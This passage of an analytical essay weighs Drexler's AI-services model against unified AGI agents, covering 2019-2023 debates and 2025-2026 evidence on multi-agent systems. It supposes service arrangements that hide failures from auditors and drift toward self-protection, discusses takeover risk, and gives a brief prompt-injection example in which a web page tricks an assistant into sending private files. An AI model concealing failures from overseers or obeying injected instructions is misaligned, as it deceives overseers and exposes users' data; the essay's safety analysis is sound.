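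Ngo therefore identifies where long-term goals would be most dangerous and gives some reasons they might appear there, but does not show that managing long projects has to produce them.

### Agency without an agent in charge

Drexler argues that a system of services need not behave like one agent. He points out that there is no standard way to add up the services' utilities, and that a service which is a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt its behavior to another service's purpose. He also considers it circular to argue that a loose system would turn itself into a willful agent to gain power, because it would already need a will to do so.

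That reply does not cover selection, which can produce goal-directed behavior without anyone planning it. Suppose a company rearranges its services every month and keeps whichever arrangement earned the most. One arrangement happens to make it hard for customers to leave, and another to produce reports that hide its failures from the auditors. The company keeps both, and after enough rounds the system may act as though it were protecting itself, even if no service contains a plan to do so.

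Drexler notes that evolution produced powerful agents, including humans, from simpler cognitive systems, and concludes that the unintended emergence of agents "must be a real concern". He expects odd interactions between services to be routine, so developers will get used to spotting them and learn which designs to avoid. This would work better for failures that show up quickly than for arrangements that survive because their failures stay hidden. Nobody in these exchanges gave a testable description of how services would turn into agents, which would require the kind of definitions that Kovarik's group had trouble finding.

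### Building an agent on purpose

Someone could also build an agent deliberately. Drexler hopes that people will have time to prepare defenses with the help of AI services before AGI agents arrive. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why there would be enough time, since someone could connect the services to form an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they were good enough.

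Shah guessed that Drexler would say an agent could do little that the services couldn't, so building one quickly would not allow anyone to take over the world. Dai was not satisfied, because Drexler would then have no reason to discuss special defenses against AGI agents at such length. Another possible explanation for the delay is that AGI agents will require conceptual breakthroughs, as Drexler notes many people think. But he also writes that comprehensive services would lower the barriers to building such agents, and he expects services to make breakthroughs in AI research.

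Dai also worried that dangerous services would arrive before protective ones, because many dangerous services need only solve narrow technical problems, while many protective ones seem to require general reasoning. For example, a service that predicts how a new technology will disrupt society would have few past cases to train on, and each is different. Dai asked how anyone would build such a service, and Shah could not say in any detail. Dai therefore opposed promoting the services model until people understood these questions better, and Ngo withdrew a closing passage that had favored making the model more likely.

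The argument about the order of arrival suggests that services could be dangerous without turning into agents, and that the defenses Drexler is counting on might not be ready when somebody does build an agent. It does not show that services turn into agents.

### From pressure to inevitability

Gwern's argument supports only a tendency toward agents. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop their adoption, "but the pressure will always be there". Sytsma roughly estimates that benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to justify giving up Agent World until 2045. A society that feared a catastrophe could reasonably value safety that highly, but a single company might not, because it would collect the profits from its agents while everyone shared the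 risk.

Ngo goes further and expects unified agents to overtake services eventually, because they will have a more efficient internal structure and will work harder to improve themselves. Shah was inclined to accept the point about self-improvement but saw no strong argument either way about structure. Shah also suggested that, given enough time, people could use services to build institutions that control new agents much as governments control most people. Ngo thought the necessary global coordination was unlikely. Shah gave something along these lines perhaps a 5% chance, but called the number completely made up.

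Of the possible routes to agents, deliberate construction is the closest to inevitable, since it takes only one group with the means and the desire. Drexler himself expects it unless people actively prevent it. But whether such an agent displaces the services around it depends on cost, reliability and how much of the work people insist on checking. In 2019, neither side had measurements that could settle those questions.

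## What later research and deployed AI show

Kovarik hoped in 2020 that other researchers would turn Drexler's informal claims into definitions and models. A few people, some from Kovarik's own group, took up parts of this work but mostly produced analogies and conjectures. Better evidence came from outside this research, once companies began using AI systems for long tasks.

### Box inversion and related work

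Jan Kulveit, one of Kovarik's five collaborators, published the box inversion hypothesis later in 2020. It grew out of a retreat in late 2018, where Drexler and Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of single agents, were at the center of a long discussion about approaches to AI safety.

In the older picture of AI risk, people keep a powerful agent in a box and fear that it will escape. In the services picture, humanity is in the box, and a growing economy of AI systems presses on it from outside. Kulveit hypothesizes that most safety problems in one picture have a counterpart in the other. The hypothesis takes its name from circle inversion, which swaps the inside of a circle with the outside. If the circle has radius 1, a point at distance r from the center moves to distance 1/r in the same direction, so a point at 0.5 moves to 2. Distances change, but two circles that crossed before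 the swap still cross after it. Kulveit expects safety problems to look quite different after the swap but keep some of their structure.

One matched pair concerns goals that nobody chose. Training is an imperfect search for a system that scores well, and researchers worry that some part of a single agent could exploit the imperfection and pursue a goal of its own. Kulveit illustrates the counterpart with research funding, which is an imperfect search for good proposals. Scientists who spend more time on applications win more grants, so their rivals do the same, until everyone has lost research time and nobody has gained any money. Anyone who refuses to take part loses out to those who do. People on LessWrong call this pattern a moloch. Kulveit worries that a system of AI services could develop molochs that act like agents.

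Box inversion is a proposal for translating problems about agents into problems about services, which Kovarik had not known how to do. It suggests where to look for a problem's counterpart, but a solution to one may not work for the other. A developer who finds a bad component inside a model can retrain the model, but nobody can retrain the whole of research funding. Kulveit describes the correspondence as inexact and still had no satisfying formal version of it in 2023. By then Kulveit guessed that the ecosystem versions of the problems accounted for most of the existential risk from AI that nobody was reducing.

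In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022), Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak introduced a research group at Charles University in Prague. One of its projects concerns ecosystems of AI services in which no single agent is strong enough to take over. The group wanted to know what forms competition would push such systems towards, and how molochs emerge. Another project, on "hierarchical agency", is closer to the question Drexler left open about when a system of services becomes an agent. Game theory describes how agents on the same level, such as two companies, deal with one another. The group wanted an equally good theory of how a company deals with its own employees, since it can exploit them and they can work against it.

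A comment under the announcement illustrates the difficulty. A three-layer neural network can be called one agent or three agents that pass messages to each other, and its training will be the same either way. A useful definition of agency would therefore have to explain why one boundary is better than another. Another commenter rejected the group's priorities, arguing that getting a single AI to do what its developers intend is far harder and more lethal than any of the other problems. The group considered the missing theory a critical bottleneck for alignment, and a November 2024 LessWrong post was still titled *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment*.

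TJ and Rose wrote *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm* to make Drexler's framework easier to understand and to connect it with other ways of thinking about AI safety. TJ did most of the thinking in 2020 and 2021, and Rose joined for the writing in 2022. TJ's initials match those of Tushant Jha, one of Kovarik's collaborators, but the front page of the sequence gives no full name.

Kovarik returned to the subject in *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (2023), which takes its title from an essay by Raemon, another LessWrong writer. Raemon argued that organizations become more warped as they add layers of management, because only the people at the top and bottom are in touch with reality, while everyone between them tries to look good to a direct supervisor. Kovarik conjectured that chains of automated jobs would drift in the same way. Some applicants already used language models to write cover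 letters, and some companies used machine learning to screen CVs. Kovarik asked what would happen once AI handled both sides of most of these exchanges and the chains then grew longer.

A manager replied that AI might shorten the chains by handling routine communication, so that one director could oversee twelve managers instead of six. If every manager could have twelve subordinates instead of six, a company with 1,200 workers would need three levels of management instead of four. Kovarik didn't know which of Raemon's assumptions would hold for AI and left that as a research question. None of this work contains a formal result or an experiment, and it didn't settle the questions from 2020.

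### What language models changed

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model (a system trained to predict text). When he reviewed the report in 2023, he thought its abstract model of AI development had held up well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. Developers were using language models to produce training data and to give feedback on other models' answers, so AI was helping to improve AI, as he had predicted, without any system rewriting itself.

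Drexler was wrong to picture specialized systems providing specialized services, since a single language model can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. This counts against his earlier argument that an efficient translator would have no capacity to spare for other jobs. He replied that developers still adapt general models to particular tasks, through further training or written instructions, and that generality makes this easier. But instructions limit what a model is supposed to do and leave most of its other abilities in place.

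Drexler recognized the danger that language models, which can imitate many kinds of people, could readily play a ruthless agent, whether or not a rational system would have reason to behave that way. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, but he still saw no persuasive argument that powerful single agents were more valuable than services.

This was Drexler's assessment of his own forecast, and some of his claims are broad enough to fit almost any outcome. If a general model counts as a service whenever someone gives it a bounded task, its success is little evidence of whether specialists can compete with it.

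Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, was more critical in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He thought the report had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion, and companies will work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 cost about $1.1 trillion. Companies could then go from automating almost no tasks to automating almost all of them soon after the general model is built.

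The figures are invented, and Barnett accepted that generality comes in degrees. He thought it might take 100,000 to 10 billion times more training computation to get from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly everything. He expected a fast transition at the lower end of that range.

Barnett still expected some specialization, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one. A company might compress a model for translation but keep a very general one for the work of a chief executive. Most of these systems would be built from a few foundation models, made by the few firms that could afford to train them. A fault in one foundation model could spread throughout the economy, although having so few developers might also make AI easier to control. This adds to Kovarik's worry about correlated failures, since services from different companies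 may be built from the same model.

Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unified entity. A critic replied in the comments that millions of copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, hardly counted as millions of AIs, because the copies had the same memories and largely the same values and so had little reason to form factions. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service and did not coordinate with other copies toward long-term goals. Both thought that a model's values might vary with its instructions, but they disagreed about how much this would matter. They had little to observe, because language models in 2023 mostly answered questions.

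### Agents at work in 2026

By late 2026, general models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies run them alone and in teams. Developers call them agents in a fairly modest sense. Anthropic, as quoted by the software writer Simon Willison, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition that does not require a long-term goal. The model runs a search or a program, then uses the result to choose its next step.

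Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used such agents to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*, the company gave Claude a long prompt and up to 12,500 hours of processor time over a 48-hour session, enough to run about 260 processors continuously. Claude chose where on each target the protein should bind, ran existing programs for protein design and folding, and screened the candidates. Claude, a general model, acted as the coordinating service, with these programs as narrow services under it.

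Narrow tools can also make a general agent more reliable. In *Agents in biology*, Luebbert describes asking several agents to retrieve genetic sequences from a virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When Luebbert's team gave the agents a fixed retrieval program, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

A larger search in September 2026 is harder to classify. Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. A series of DNA repeats next to the enzyme's gene resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

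Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes a search that AI agents ran from a single brief. Anthropic's scientists asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents then searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. Their 949 sessions used 215.6 million tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), or about 227,000 per session. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The agents scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

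An agent made the discovery outside the main line of investigation, when it noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats and checked whether any known system or published paper already described them.

By Drexler's standards this was a system of services, because a client requested a particular result and the work ended with reports. It was also a set of agents, since they planned their work and chose their own steps. Drexler had always allowed services to be agents in this sense. Unlike in his original picture, one general model filled all the roles. A planner and a reviewer that share a model may also share its blind spots, so the review was probably a weaker check than one by an independently trained system. But the model's generality was useful, because a program built only to score candidate families would not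 have examined a strange pattern nearby.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with making the discovery autonomously, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Hunt reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that the announcement had become controversial by October.

Even if Claude needed no other help, one successful search cannot show how often such searches fail or whether a single agent with the same number of tokens would have found the enzyme.

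### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports the kind of comparison that was missing in 2019. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, although one model was no longer available for two of the sets. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In the simplest team, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. The other teams had a central coordinator, let the agents debate as equals, or combined the two. This produced 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

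Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions. The members of a team shared the same maximum number of steps that a single agent had, so each member had fewer. This makes the comparison much fairer than giving every member the full limit, although the arrangements may still have used different amounts of computation.

The table shows how team scores differed from the average score of a single agent. The changes are relative, so a rise from 40% to 60% counts as +50%.

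| Task set | Work | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | −19% with a coordinator, +2% with independent agents |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | −15% to −2% |
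| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, a single agent averaged 34.9% and a team with a coordinator 63.1%. The team's agents could look into different parts of a question at the same time, while a single agent had to take them in order and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent averaged 56.8% and independent agents 17.0%. To make an object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team might assign one agent to the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting, so the extra agents used steps and messages without contributing anything.

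These results support Shah and Ngo's view that much depends on how well a task can be divided. They also suggest that teams of agents help less as models improve, since adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. But people may give better models harder work, on which a single agent again scores poorly.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed at the tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. A coordinator that checks work still seems to contain errors.

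The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain than the others because each combination covered only 20 tasks, so a single task could change a combination's score by five percentage points. The study's statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations. The AI models in the study predate the best ones of late 2026.

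Kim and colleagues tested teams of general models, which is the most important limitation for the argument about services. Drexler and his critics disagreed about whether separately trained specialists could match one integrated system. The study measured the drawbacks of coordination, but not the value of specialized training.

Anthropic reported an even larger advantage for teams in 2025. Its research system has a lead agent that plans a search and creates other agents to do parts of it in parallel. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* reports that a team using two Claude models outperformed a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. But differences in token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Much of the advantage may therefore come from doing more work rather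 than dividing it. Anthropic warns in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that teams are a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and says that most coding offers less work to do in parallel than research does. The software results from Kim and colleagues are consistent with this.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), researchers had teams of different numbers of agents build applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept growing. Eight isn't necessarily the best team size, because token use per agent doesn't measure the quality of the applications. The result also doesn't rule out much larger teams for work that divides easily, such as searching a database.

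### Limiting what each agent can do

Drexler recommended services largely because he thought they would be safer, but none of these comparisons measures safety. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, including Gavenčiak from the Prague group, makes a similar recommendation for today's AI. It proposes that developers build systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities, information, resources and permissions, and monitor what passes between the agents.

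One example is an office assistant that can read private files, browse untrusted websites and send messages to outsiders. A malicious web page could trick it into sending the files to a stranger. If no single agent has all three abilities, the attack becomes harder, and the owners can check what one agent passes to another. This protection works even if every agent runs on the same general model.

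Limiting abilities is harder. Hyland and colleagues accept that planning, persuasion and technical knowledge can serve both good and harmful purposes, so developers may be unable to remove dangerous abilities without losing useful ones. They also accept that some work, such as open-ended scientific research, may need general agents, and that a group of limited agents can behave in ways that are hard to predict. They consider some loss of general capability for a given amount of computation worth accepting. They argue for a research program and do not test whether limited agents are safer in practice.

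Hyland and colleagues also return to Ngo's worry about the coordinating service. If it needs broad abilities and unrestricted access to information and tools, it becomes the powerful single system that the design was supposed to avoid. They suggest giving coordinators narrow powers, having several check one another, and referring risky decisions to people. Companies already sell systems with coordinators. Anthropic's Claude Science, as R&D World describes it, has a coordinating agent that creates specialists for individual tasks and a reviewer that checks their citations and calculations. Splitting up the coordinator's job would add more of the handovers that hurt performance in Minecraft, and none of these studies measured how much safer it would make the system.
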